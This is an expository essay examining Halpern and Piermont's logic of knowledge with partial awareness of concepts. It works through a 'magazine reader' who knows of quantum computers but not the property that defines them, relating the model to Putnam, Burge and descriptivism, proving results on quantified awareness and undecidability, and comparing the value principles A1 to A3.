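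To translate this model, we take a single object *d* and turn each basic proposition *p* into a sentence P(*d*). We can think of *d* as the world, so that "it is raining" becomes "the world is rainy". A variable *X* over sentences becomes *X*(*d*), and the states and awareness sets carry over. Halpern and Piermont say it is easy to see that a sentence is true in the original model if and only if its translation is true in the new one.

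This is not quite right, because the variables range over different things. In Halpern and Rêgo's model a variable can stand for any sentence without quantifiers, including one about what somebody knows. In Halpern and Piermont's it can stand only for a Boolean combination of properties. Suppose *p* is the only basic proposition, Ann and Bob are both aware of it, and there are three states:

| State | Is *p* true? | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible |
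| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | no | 3 | 2, 3 |

In state 1 Ann knows *p*, but she does not know whether Bob knows it, because he knows it in state 1 but not in state 2. So the sentence "something is true that Ann does not know" is true in Halpern and Rêgo's model, with "Bob knows *p*" as the example. In the translation, the variable can stand only for P and combinations built from it. Those that are true of *d* in state 1 are equivalent either to P or to "P or not P", and Ann knows that both are true of *d*, so the translated sentence is false.

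The translation works for sentences in which the variables occur only inside awareness operators, such as "Ann is aware of something that Bob is unaware of". For Halpern and Rêgo, awareness of a sentence depends only on its basic propositions, so for any sentence about knowledge there is a Boolean combination that requires the same awareness. For the translation to work in general, the two kinds of variable would have to range over the same expressions. We would also have to leave out implicit knowledge, which is in Halpern and Rêgo's full language but not in Halpern and Piermont's.

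*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) returns to a propositional model of this kind and adds probabilities. An agent in the model represents what she is unaware of with "shadow propositions", which stand in for propositions she cannot articulate. Because the model has no definitions, a shadow proposition, unlike QP in "quantum computer", is never part of the meaning of a word she already has.

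The other special case is Board and Chung's object-based model, in which awareness depends only on the objects a sentence mentions. Halpern and Piermont's method for reproducing the model loses this feature, which is its purpose. Board and colleagues give an example with two objects, which we can take to be a dog and a cat, and an agent who is aware only of the dog. In their model, this agent is aware of "the dog barks", and even of "the dog meows", but not of "the cat meows". In Halpern and Piermont's model, every agent has every name and awareness ignores which name a sentence uses, so the agent is aware of both "the dog meows" and "the cat meows" or of neither.

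We can fix this by letting awareness sets omit names and putting every property in all of them. A person is then aware of a sentence exactly when her awareness set contains every name in it, which is the object-based rule. Some of Board and Chung's models need a further change, because they allow different objects to be real in different states. Board and Chung describe a legislator who is aware of the right to free speech and wonders whether there are any rights he has not thought of. In one of the two states he considers possible, free speech is the only real right, and in the other there is also a right to choose one's own fate. If the names were the same in every state, there would be an unfamiliar right in both states or in neither, so he could not be unsure whether one exists. To represent him, Halpern and Piermont would have to let the list of names vary between states, as they already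 do for properties and concepts.

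## Can someone have a concept without knowing what defines it?

Halpern and Piermont's model assumes that an agent can have a concept without being aware of the properties that define it, and that every concept is some Boolean combination of properties. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about both assumptions for decades. Halpern and Piermont cite none of this work, so the comparisons in this section are not theirs.

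In the classical theory of concepts, every complex concept has an analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this as a set of conditions that are each necessary for falling under the concept and together sufficient. "Computer and QP" is one such analysis. Any other Boolean combination can also serve as one, because we can rewrite it as conditions joined by "and". Traditionally, having a concept also meant knowing its analysis. Halpern and Piermont keep the analysis but do not require the agent to know it.

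### Elms, gold and water

Fritz and Lederman observe that someone who cannot conceive of a thing does not understand the words for it in any language. So if the magazine reader understands "quantum computer", she can conceive of one. The question is then how much she has to know to understand the term.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that a speaker may need to know very little about a thing for a word to refer to it. Putnam himself could not tell an elm from a beech, and all he could say about either was that it is a common deciduous tree. But his word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Nothing he knew about the trees explains this, because he knew the same things about both.

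Putnam explained this by saying that speakers divide the labour. Many people have reasons to talk about gold, but few of them can test for it. The others "can rely on a special subclass of speakers", he writes in a passage that Cappelen and Deutsch quote in *Reference without Deference*.

The elm case fits the model well. Let "elm" mean "tree with L" and "beech" mean "tree with L′", where L and L′ are leaf features that Putnam has no notion of. His awareness set contains "tree", "elm" and "beech". An elm and a beech then have the same properties on his list but fall under different concepts, just like the two computers. If he wants an elm for his garden, A2 allows that preference but A3 does not.

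Putnam also imagined a case with no experts to rely on. The lakes of a distant planet contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the two liquids. Putnam held that "water" on Earth applied only to H₂O even then, because people used it for whatever was the same liquid as the samples around them. The model allows for this as well, since a state's language can include properties that no agent is aware of. "The same liquid as" is a relation between two things, and the model has only one-place properties. Halpern and Piermont say they could easily add relations.

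Putnam did set a minimum for acquiring a word. Someone who points at a snowball and asks if it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger". The model has no such minimum, because an awareness set may contain "quantum computer" and no properties. The magazine reader knows that a quantum computer is a computer and that it factors integers quickly, so she would meet such a minimum. To exclude people who have only seen the word in print, we could require an agent to be aware of at least one property shared by everything the concept applies to.

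### The patient with arthritis

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, makes a similar argument about thoughts. His example has three steps.

In Burge's thought experiment, a man has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the man with the same bodily history and experiences in a different community, where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments like the one in his thigh. Burge concludes that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither "arthritis" nor any other word he uses means arthritis. What he thinks therefore depends partly on how other people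 use their words.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, philosophers commonly rejected this conclusion at first, but few still denied it by the early twenty-first century. McKinsey resists it in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* because he thinks the argument falls far short of showing what its proponents claim.

The example of the magazine reader needs only the first step, in which a man has beliefs about arthritis without knowing its definition. His problem differs from hers because he presumably has the notions of a joint and of inflammation, so he is aware of everything in the definition but wrong about what it is. The model can represent a man who is *unsure* whether arthritis is limited to the joints by giving the word different definitions in two states he considers possible. It cannot represent a man convinced of the wrong definition, because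 its agents always consider the actual state possible. We would have to add probabilities and let him assign almost all of the probability to the wrong state.

Burge's second community also raises a question about what counts as one concept. When "quantum computer" means "C and QP" in one state and "C and QP′" in another, Halpern and Piermont treat it as one concept with two definitions. Burge would presumably say there are two concepts with the same name. On that view, the magazine reader's awareness set contains a word, and she does not know which concept it expresses. This makes no difference to what she can ask for in a shop, but it matters to whether she is asking for the same thing in both states.

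### Does she have a description after all?

Descriptivists hold that a word applies to whatever fits a description that the speaker associates with it. Their standard reply to Putnam is that, because he lets experts correct him about elms, he does have a criterion: an elm is whatever meets the experts' criteria for "elm". *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination* (Schroeter and Schroeter, 2016) sets out this reply before proposing an alternative.

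John Searle similarly defended the description theory of names. Suppose someone knows Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but a man named Schmidt actually produced the proof. Her description then fits Schmidt, although she seems to be talking about Gödel. As Cohen (2008) explains, Searle answers that she has a second description, "the man called 'Gödel' in my linguistic community", which fits Gödel.

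If the descriptivists are right, the magazine reader is aware of a property E that separates the machines, that of being called a quantum computer by experts. Since *q* has E and *c* does not, even A3 lets her prefer *q*. Adding a predicate for E to her language therefore removes the disagreement between A2 and A3 about her case. Halpern and Piermont stress that their principles are very sensitive to the choice of language, and they make a related point about someone who prefers a stock because other people are buying it. If his language has a predicate meaning "other people like it", he may be able to distinguish the stocks.

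But she values the machine for QP, not for E. If the experts adopted a new name for quantum computers, *q* would lose E, and she would have no reason to want it less. If they had called some machine a quantum computer by mistake, she would not want it once she found out. E is a thin property that helps her find the right machine, but she does not understand QP, which makes it the right one. The formal statement of A3 does not exclude E, so a theorist who wants A3 to mean that she ignores differences she does not understand has to keep E off the list of properties.

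In David Chalmers and Frank Jackson's version of descriptivism, a speaker does not need an explicit description of what her word applies to. They ask how she would apply the word to a possible situation if she had full information about it and could reason perfectly. As Schroeter and Schroeter describe the view, these ideal judgments determine what the word applies to. The magazine reader's ideal judgments would pick out the machines with QP in one state and those with QP′ in another, as the model's definitions do. But full information about the first state would include the fact that the machine has QP. She would have to become aware of QP before she could take this in, so she cannot yet apply the criterion that Chalmers and Jackson attribute to her.

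Cappelen and Deutsch argue that speakers can share a meaning with experts without deferring to them. Someone who thinks religious gurus are the real experts on arthritis still means arthritis by the word. It is also hard to identify the relevant experts, since a leading specialist might speak only Mandarin and could hardly settle what an English word means. Cappelen and Deutsch accept that we should trust doctors about arthritis, but they deny that this trust gives our word its meaning. Schroeter and Schroeter suggest that people share a concept partly because of historical links between their uses of it. If so, the magazine reader has the concept because she picked it up from the article, and she needs no description. This account fits the model better, because an agent's awareness set can contain "quantum computer" without containing anything like E.

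### Concepts without neat definitions

The second assumption is less certain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that philosophers have produced few successful definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word applies to may have only family resemblances, meaning overlapping similarities with no feature common to all. His best-known example was the word "game".

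The model can represent many family resemblances, because definitions may use "or". If a term applies to anything with at least two of the features F, G and H, no single feature is required, and the definition is

(F ∧ G) ∨ (F ∧ H) ∨ (G ∧ H).

More generally, if there are finitely many features and they settle what the term applies to, some Boolean combination of them will apply to exactly the same things. Suppose someone is aware of F and G but not of H. She can work out that the term applies to a thing with both F and G, and that it does not apply to a thing with neither. If a thing has exactly one of them, she cannot tell. The magazine reader is worse off, because the properties she is aware of can only rule machines out.

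A concept can also be useless to a buyer if its definition contains an "or". Putnam points out that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions. If "quantum computer" likewise covered both machines with QP and machines with QP′ in the same state, someone who wanted only QP could not get it by asking for a quantum computer, even if she knew which state she was in.

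Wittgenstein also doubted that the relevant features form a closed list. Somebody may invent a game that resembles earlier games in a way nobody has thought of, and it may not yet be settled whether "game" applies to it. The model can represent an agent who is unsure which features count by varying the definition between states. But each state has a complete definition, so once a term is in a state's language, it either applies to an object or does not. To represent an unsettled case, we would have to change the model's rules for truth.

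Psychologists have raised a different objection. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for "bird". This does not refute the assumption, because a penguin is still a bird. In experiments that Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman published in 1983, people even rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition. If we want typicality to affect value, we can add it as another property.

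A concept that applies by degree is harder to accommodate. For example, there may be no exact point at which a shrub becomes a tree. We could give each state its own cut-off, but that treats a borderline case as one where the agent does not know the answer, rather than one where there is no answer. Otherwise, we would have to replace true and false with degrees, and A2 would compare how far each concept applies to an object instead of whether it applies.

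Jerry Fodor's more basic objection is that most concepts expressed by single words have no structure, so they are not built from definitions or prototypes. If "quantum computer" were like this, the magazine reader would not be missing any part of the concept. We could respond by making "quantum computer" itself a property, but then A2 and A3 would again agree about her. A better response is to treat the model's definitions as descriptions of machines rather than of anything in a person's mind. Fodor could accept that every quantum computer has QP while denying that QP is part of the concept. The formal model would stay the same, and partial awareness would mean having a concept without being aware of all the properties that determine which things fall under it. This interpretation also suits "water", which people understood long before anyone had heard of H₂O.

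### Shades without names

People also perceive differences they have no standing concept for. Someone choosing paint may see that two red samples differ slightly and prefer the one on the left, although she has no name for either shade. Gareth Evans asked in 1982 whether it makes sense to say we have a separate concept for every shade we can distinguish. As *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* explains, Evans expected the answer to be no, but John McDowell replied that we can form a concept by pointing. The customer can think of the left-hand sample as "coloured thus" while she looks at it.

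In the model, she is unaware of both shades and of any concept that separates the samples. A2 and A3 therefore require her to value the samples equally, and only A1 allows her preference. This is strange, because she can see the difference between the samples, whereas the magazine reader has only a word for the difference in her case. If McDowell is right, we should add "coloured thus" to her awareness set, and then even A3 allows the preference.

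Sean Kelly argues in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* that such concepts cannot in general capture what we perceive. He thinks that having a concept of a shade requires being able to recognise it again, but people can tell two shades apart side by side even when they could not recognise either one later. If Kelly is right, the customer may have no concept of the shade even while she is looking at it, and A2 wrongly rules out a preference based on what she sees.

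Whether she can express the difference is partly a separate question. With the samples in front of her, she can tell the shop assistant that she wants this colour. At home without them, she may want the same shade just as much but have no way to ask for it.

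## What can she know about a property she cannot name?

The magazine reader cannot say "this machine has QP", but she can say that *some* property makes a computer a quantum computer. She uses a variable where the name would go. Halpern and Piermont write her knowledge as

*K*(∃*P*∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*))),

where *P* is a variable over properties. In words, she knows that there is a property *P* such that the quantum computers are exactly the computers with *P*. The sentence contains only the symbols Q and C, and she is aware of both. It is true in the two-computer model because QP can replace *P*, but she doesn't have to make that replacement herself.

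The order of *K* and ∃ matters. The sentence

∃*P* *K*(∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*)))

means that there is a particular property which she knows to be the right one. This is false. QP does not qualify, because explicit knowledge requires awareness, and the expressions she is aware of contain only C, which cannot separate two computers. In the same way, a hostess may know that one of her guests took the spoons without knowing of any guest that he took them.

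The first sentence is weaker than it looks, because it is equivalent to "every quantum computer is a computer". By the axiom for concepts, some combination of properties applies to exactly the things that Q applies to, so if every quantum computer is a computer, we can use that combination as *P*. The sentence would be true even if "quantum computer" were just a fancy term for a computer, since *P* could then be "C or not C".

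Halpern and Piermont take the sentence to mean that she knows of a distinction between the two kinds of computer. For that, she also has to know that some computers are not quantum computers. To express her own unawareness, she can add

∀*P*(*A*(*P*(*q*)) ⇒ ¬∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*))),

which means that no property she is aware of does the job. She knows this too in the two-computer model. It would not be enough to say that some property she is *unaware* of does the job, because we can turn any familiar expression into an unfamiliar one by adding "and either R or not R", where R is a property she has never heard of.

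### Variables for sentences

Halpern and Rêgo introduced this use of variables in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2009). In one of their examples, an investor and a fund broker both know that the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow, but only the broker is aware that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor knows that the broker is aware of something he is not, but he cannot say what it is.

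Awareness depends on wording, so Halpern and Rêgo's variables stand for sentences rather than sets of states, just as Halpern and Piermont's stand for expressions. Halpern and Rêgo's variables cannot stand for all sentences, because checking whether ∀*x* *x* ("every sentence is true") is true would then require checking every sentence, including ∀*x* *x* itself. Halpern and Rêgo avoid this circularity by using only sentences without quantifiers. Halpern and Piermont's property variables also avoid it, because they stand for Boolean combinations of properties, which contain no quantifiers.

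### Why the states need different languages

In the 2009 logic every state has the same language, and this causes a problem, because anyone who is aware of every property in the language must then know that she is. Her awareness set and the language are the same in all the states she considers possible, so "I am aware of every property" is true in all of them. She is also aware of this sentence, because it contains no property or concept symbols that she could be missing, and so she knows it.

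The same reasoning applies if she is missing a property: she is missing it in every state she considers possible, so she knows that she is missing something. In either case she cannot be unsure, and the sentence

¬*K*(∀*P* *A*(*P*(*q*))) ∧ ¬*K*¬(∀*P* *A*(*P*(*q*)))

is false in every state of every model. Schipper calls this a serious limitation, because it is natural to wonder whether one has thought of everything. In their sequel, which appeared in a journal in 2013, Halpern and Rêgo solve the problem by giving each state its own language, and Halpern and Piermont do the same.

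For example, the magazine reader may wonder whether "quantum computer" is only a sales term. She considers two states possible. In the first, the properties are C and QP, and Q means "C and QP". In the second, C is the only property, and Q means "C". Her awareness set contains C and Q in both states, so it lacks QP in the first but includes every property in the second. She therefore does not know whether she is aware of every property.

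In the second state, Q must apply to both machines. If she knew that Q applied to *q* but not to *c*, every state she considers possible would need a property besides C to separate them, and she would know that she was missing one. A buyer who is aware of no property except C can therefore think that she may be fully aware only if she doubts that Q separates the two machines.

False confidence remains impossible, because Halpern and Piermont assume that an agent always considers the actual state possible. If she is missing a property in that state, she cannot rule out that she is missing one. So the model cannot represent a man who has overlooked the city regulations and is sure he has thought of everything. Halpern and Piermont drop this assumption in *Dynamic Awareness*, their model with shadow propositions.

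Some states the magazine reader considers possible include QP in their language, although she has never heard of it. Halpern and Rêgo explain that such a symbol is only a label for something she is unaware of. Swapping two of these labels throughout a model changes nothing she knows, but the number of labels does matter. Suppose she thinks that the seller may be aware of a property she has never heard of, and that the manufacturer may be aware of another that neither she nor the seller has heard of. She then has to consider possible a state with at least two properties she is unaware of.

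### Can she work out what the missing property implies?

Halpern and Piermont claim that the magazine reader can reason about QP "at a sophisticated level". Let R be a property she is aware of, such as factoring integers quickly, and suppose she knows that

∀*P*∀*x*((Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*)) ⇒ (*P*(*x*) ⇒ R(*x*))).

They say that this and the definition of a quantum computer together imply that she knows that QP implies R. "QP implies R" follows logically from the sentence. If we replace *P* with QP, the definition makes the part before the main arrow true of every object, so everything with QP must have R.

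We still need to check whether she could know the sentence at all. Halpern and Piermont do not go through the cases, so the following check is not theirs. It assumes that every quantum computer is a computer, as their definition implies.

| What *x* is | When Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*) is true | What the sentence requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quantum computer | when *x* has *P* | *x* has R |
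| Any other computer | when *x* lacks *P* | nothing |
| Not a computer | always | *x* has R |

The last row is the problem. A teapot is neither a quantum computer nor a computer with *P*, so the two sides of the ⇔ agree whatever *P* is. The sentence has to hold for every *P*, including "C or not C", which the teapot has, so the teapot must have R. As printed, the sentence implies that everything except ordinary computers factors integers quickly. If the shop also sells teapots, the sentence is false, so she cannot know it.

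Perhaps the brackets are in the wrong place, and Halpern and Piermont meant to consider only those properties that work for all objects at once:

∀*P*(∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*)) ⇒ ∀*x*(*P*(*x*) ⇒ R(*x*))).

This does not help. "QP or not C" works for all objects at once, and every teapot has it.

We can repair the sentence by restricting it to computers:

∀*P*∀*x*((C(*x*) ∧ (Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*))) ⇒ (*P*(*x*) ⇒ R(*x*))).

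This removes the last row and leaves only the requirement that every quantum computer has R. She may well know this, since she read in the magazine that quantum computers factor integers quickly. But she can say it without a variable for properties, as ∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇒ R(*x*)). It also no longer follows that QP implies R, only that *computers* with QP have R. A sensor might have QP and be unable to factor anything.

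In either version, only the theorist draws the conclusion. The agent does not explicitly know that QP implies R, because she is not aware of QP.

More generally, her description of the missing property implies that, among computers, exactly the quantum ones have it. She could already express that with the term "quantum computer". The description leaves open which things other than computers have the property.

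A second concept does not help as much as one might expect. Suppose she has also heard of quantum sensors and thinks that the same property makes a computer a quantum computer and a sensor a quantum sensor. With E for "sensor" and S for "quantum sensor", she could try

∃*P*(∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*)) ∧ ∀*x*(S(*x*) ⇔ E(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*))).

If nothing is both a computer and a sensor, this is true whenever quantum computers are computers and quantum sensors are sensors, because we can always get a suitable *P* by joining the definitions of Q and S with "or". To express her thought, we would need a variable that ranges only over basic properties, not combinations of them.

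The variable is more useful for talking about what other people are aware of. With *A*ₛ for the seller's awareness, she can say

∃*P*(*A*ₛ(*P*(*q*)) ∧ ∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*))),

which means that the seller is aware of a property that makes a computer a quantum computer. Whether this is true depends on the seller's vocabulary, so it does not follow from any list of which machines are quantum computers. Halpern and Rêgo also want an agent to be able to know that somebody else knows a fact she is unaware of. They add that she may eventually have so much partial information about such a fact that she can describe it well enough to communicate about it. At that point, they note, people usually invent a name.

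### Two missing properties

The magazine reader may want a machine with QP but not one with QP′, without being aware of either property. Suppose the shop has a machine *m*, which has QP but not QP′ in state *s*, and QP′ but not QP in state *s*′. In both states, "quantum computer" means "C and either QP or QP′". She knows that *m* is a quantum computer, but not which state is actual. As in Halpern and Piermont's original example, she cannot ask for only the kind she wants.

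We can prove this by swapping the labels QP and QP′ throughout the model, which turns *s* into an exact copy of the original *s*′ and *s*′ into an exact copy of the original *s*. A sentence that mentions neither QP nor QP′ keeps its truth value under the swap, so it is true in both states or false in both. Every sentence she is aware of is of this kind. She therefore cannot state any condition that holds in *s* and fails in *s*′, even if she uses quantifiers or talks about what the seller knows.

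The proof requires the rest of the model to treat QP and QP′ alike. Suppose there is also a machine *h* on display that has only QP in both states and otherwise matches *m*. Then she can say

∀*P*(*P*(*m*) ⇔ *P*(*h*)),

meaning that *m* has exactly the same properties as *h*. This is true in *s* and false in *s*′, so she can ask for a machine just like the one on display. But it is a crude condition, because it also fails if *m* is a different colour.

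Halpern and Piermont's own solution gives the buyer another concept, T, a company's product line that consists of exactly the computers with QP′. She can now ask for a quantum computer that is not a T, and could put this condition in a contract. The condition excludes any machine with both QP and QP′, which is what she wants if she objects to QP′ itself. If she only cares about having QP, it excludes too much.

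They suppose she knows that T means "C and QP′", but she cannot explicitly know this because she is unaware of QP′. She can know that the T machines are quantum computers, but this gives her no reason to avoid them. She needs a reason she can understand, such as a warning from a friend who is aware of both properties.

### What can be proved, and what can be computed

Halpern and Piermont list axioms and rules and prove them sound and complete if the language as a whole has infinitely many properties. A sentence is valid if, in every model, it is true in every state whose language contains it. Completeness means that every valid sentence is provable. For soundness, we have to correct the axiom that lets a concept replace a property variable, but their completeness proof does not seem to need the part we drop.

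Some axioms differ from the usual ones because the language varies from state to state. In many logics, if someone knows of each thing that it meets a condition, then she knows that everything meets it. This holds here for objects, which have the same names in all states, but it fails for properties. Suppose C is the only property in the actual state and she is aware of it. Then she knows, of every property there is, that she is aware of it. But she may consider it possible that the state is one with another property, and in that case she does not know that she is aware of every property.

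Under another axiom, if she is unaware of every property, she knows that she is unaware of every property. Schipper points out that a similar axiom of Halpern and Rêgo's looks paradoxical, because it requires her to be aware that she is unaware of everything. She can be aware of this because "everything" covers only sentences without quantifiers, and the sentence "she is unaware of everything" contains one.

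The requirement of infinitely many properties comes from modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". Halpern and Rêgo found that this rule can fail when a sentence is missing from a state's language. For example, suppose F and G are the only properties, and consider these two sentences:

- φ: *q* either has F or lacks it, and either has G or lacks it.
- ψ: if she is aware of every property, she knows that she is.

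φ is valid. "If φ then ψ" mentions both F and G, so it belongs only to states with the full language. If she is aware of both properties, no state she considers possible can have a third, so ψ is true there and "if φ then ψ" is valid. But ψ on its own also belongs to states where F is the only property, and there it can be false, because she may consider a state with G possible. If there are infinitely many properties, no sentence can mention all of them, and the rule is sound. A single state may still have only a few.

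Completeness makes validity recursively enumerable, which means that a computer could list all the valid sentences by generating one proof after another. But Halpern and Piermont also show that validity is undecidable if there are at least two properties, so no program can correctly determine for every sentence whether it is valid. If a sentence is not valid, the search for a proof may never end. For finitely many properties, their argument shows that validity is undecidable but not that it is recursively enumerable, because the listing depends on the axioms.

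They rely on a trick that Saul Kripke published in 1962. Logicians already knew that first-order logic is undecidable if it has a single two-place relation, such as "*x* admires *y*". Kripke imitated the relation with two one-place properties, F and G. For each pair in which *a* admires *b*, we add a state in which only *a* has F and only *b* has G. Then "for all she knows, *a* has F and *b* has G", or

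¬*K*¬(F(*a*) ∧ G(*b*)),

is true exactly when *a* admires *b*. So the undecidability does not come from unawareness or from quantifying over properties. It already arises when we combine knowledge with quantifiers over objects. In Halpern and Rêgo's 2009 logic, which has no objects, awareness does make a difference: with a single agent who always knows what she does not know, validity is decidable without the awareness operator and undecidable with it.

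A single one-place property is enough to make many first-order modal logics undecidable, as Rybakov and Shkatov (2017) show in *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables*. Their list of such logics does not include S5, the logic Halpern and Piermont use for knowledge. Agadzhanian, Rybakov and Shkatov (2023) note in *Algorithmic complexity of monadic multimodal predicate logics with equality* that Kripke's trick does not work when there are only finitely many possible worlds. In a small model such as the one with two computers, we can check any given sentence by going through the cases.

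*A Logic for Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2014) offers a decidable alternative. It replaces the quantifiers with two new expressions, "she is aware of everything" and "she is aware of everything that he is aware of". These are enough for all of Halpern and Rêgo's motivating examples, including the investor and the broker, but not for the magazine reader, who needs to say that some property makes a computer a quantum computer.

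The undecidability also shows how much Halpern and Piermont idealise her. In their model, an agent is limited only by the words she lacks. She knows every valid sentence that she is aware of, and whatever follows from her knowledge, provided she is aware of it. With two or more properties in her vocabulary, she would know the answers to questions that no program can settle in general.

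## When may two objects differ in value if she cannot say how they differ?

Halpern and Piermont add utilities to their model to represent what a machine is worth to the magazine reader. Each agent assigns each object *d* a value in each state *s*, which we can write as U(*d*, *s*). They assume that the value of several objects is the sum of their separate values, so if the quantum computer *q* is worth 8 and the conventional computer *c* is worth 5, owning both is worth 13. This assumption excludes objects like a left shoe and a right shoe, which are worth much more together than apart, and machines whose unfamiliar property is useful only in combination with another device.

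The principles compare an object's lists of properties and concepts. We can write Prop(*d*, *s*) and Con(*d*, *s*) for the full lists in state *s*, and Propₐ(*d*, *s*) and Conₐ(*d*, *s*) for the parts that the agent is aware of there. For all objects *d* and *d*′ and all states *s* and *s*′, the principles are:

- A1: if Prop(*d*, *s*) = Prop(*d*′, *s*′), then U(*d*, *s*) = U(*d*′, *s*′).
- A2: if Propₐ(*d*, *s*) = Propₐ(*d*′, *s*′) and Conₐ(*d*, *s*) = Conₐ(*d*′, *s*′), then U(*d*, *s*) = U(*d*′, *s*′).
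- A3: if Propₐ(*d*, *s*) = Propₐ(*d*′, *s*′), then U(*d*, *s*) = U(*d*′, *s*′).

A1 allows a property the agent has never heard of to affect an object's value. A2 allows this only if she has a term that marks the property, and A3, which Halpern and Piermont call "neutrality towards unawareness", never allows it. Under A1, she can therefore value two objects differently even if she can't express any distinction between them. Halpern and Piermont say this too, but earlier they introduce A1 as the weakest condition that makes value depend only on what the agent can articulate, which is a description of A2.

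The three principles only give conditions under which two values must be equal, so someone who values every machine at 5 satisfies all of them.

In the two-computer model, both machines have C, only *q* has QP, and "quantum computer" (Q) means "C and QP". Whether the agent may value *q* at 8 and *c* at 5 depends on what she is aware of:

| She is aware of | Her list for *q* | Her list for *c* | A1 | A2 | A3 |
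| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | C | C | yes | no | no |
| C and Q | C, Q | C | yes | yes | no |
| C, Q and QP | C, Q, QP | C | yes | yes | yes |

The magazine reader is in the second row.

### Preferring what she can only point to

It may seem odd that someone aware only of C could prefer *q* at all. But every agent in the model has a name for every object, so she can say "I'll take *q*", just as a customer can point at one of two machines on a shelf. She even knows that the machines differ. The sentence

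∃*P*(*P*(*q*) ∧ ¬*P*(*c*)),

The sentence "*q* has some property that *c* lacks" contains no property or concept symbol that she could be unaware of. It is true because of QP, so she explicitly knows it.

This gives her no reason to prefer *q*, though, since *c* also has a property that *q* lacks, namely "not QP". Nothing she knows in this model favours either machine. Swapping the names *q* and *c* in any sentence and replacing QP with "not QP" never changes whether the sentence is true. The sentences she is aware of don't mention QP, so whatever she can truly say about *q* and *c* stays true when just the names are swapped. A1 allows her to value *q* at 8 and *c* at 5, or the reverse, and what she knows fits both equally well. Once she has the term Q, the symmetry is gone, because Q applies to *q* and not to *c*.

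Names don't count as a difference under any of the principles. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) uses a more permissive rule, under which a player can prefer one state of the world to another exactly when she can describe the difference in the language of the game. If that language includes "she gets *q*" and "she gets *c*", she may value the two outcomes however she likes. But A1 requires her to value *q* and *c* equally if only their names distinguish them. This makes sentimental value harder to accommodate. A widow may want her own wedding ring rather than a perfect copy, and A1 allows this only if the language has a property such as "is the ring she was married with".

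### Stocks and cryptocurrencies

Halpern and Piermont defend A1 with the example of an investor who prefers stock *d* to stock *d*′ but cannot say what is better about it. He sees other people buying *d* and not *d*′, and assumes that *d* has some good property P that he is unaware of.

Suppose he considers two states possible. In *s*, *d* has P and *d*′ does not. In *t*, the language does not contain P, and nothing distinguishes the stocks. A stock is worth 8 to him with P and 5 without it. The model has no probabilities, but if he thinks the two states are equally likely, *d* is worth 6.5 to him on average and *d*′ is worth 5. A1 allows these values, but A2 and A3 do not, because in *s* the stocks look the same on his list and he values them differently.

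We now add a predicate L, "other people like it", which he is aware of and which is true of *d* in both states. His lists for *d* and *d*′ then differ, so A2 and A3 both let him prefer *d*.

But adding L does not make the original values acceptable. His list for *d* is now the same in *s* as in *t*, so A2 and A3 require him to value *d* equally in both states. He may value it at 6.5 in each, but not at 8 in one and 5 in the other. He still ranks *d* above *d*′, but in the model he now values popularity itself, whether or not the popular stock has P.

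The example supports A1 less than it first appears to. If the investor can see other people buying *d*, he can presumably say so, and then any realistic description of him would include L. The customer who prefers one of two slightly different reds is a better example, because she may have no words for what she sees.

Halpern and Piermont remark that reasoning like the investor's seems to play a role in the high valuation of some cryptocurrencies. That may be true of people who think a popular coin must have some technical merit they don't understand. Others buy a coin only because they expect to resell it, and they need not believe it has any hidden merit. A1 excludes this motive, because it requires two coins with the same properties to have the same value even if the next buyer would pay more for one of them. Halpern and Piermont's language can describe what other people know, but the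 lists contain only properties and concepts, so other people's knowledge cannot affect an object's value unless we make that knowledge a property of the object.

The exclusion matters outside finance too. In an example from Bjorndahl and colleagues, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. He gets 1 if he proposes when she doesn't expect it or holds back when she does, and 0 otherwise. His utility depends on both his action and her beliefs, so Bjorndahl and colleagues define it on complete descriptions of the situation, including who believes what.

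### How the principles are related

Halpern and Piermont say that A3 immediately implies both A1 and A2. This is right if we compare objects within a single state, and in that case A2 also implies A1. Objects with all the same properties fall under all the same concepts, so any two objects that A1 requires her to value equally look the same on her lists, and A2 also requires her to value them equally. A3 requires equal values whenever A2 does, because A3 needs only the property lists to match. The valuation table shows that none of these implications can be reversed.

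A3 also implies A2 when we compare objects in different states, but neither has to imply A1. Suppose *q* has C and QP in both *s* and *t*, while *c* has only C and is worth 5 throughout.

| What changes | Value of *q* in *s* | Value of *q* in *t* | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is aware of C in *s*, and of C and QP in *t* | 5 | 8 | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
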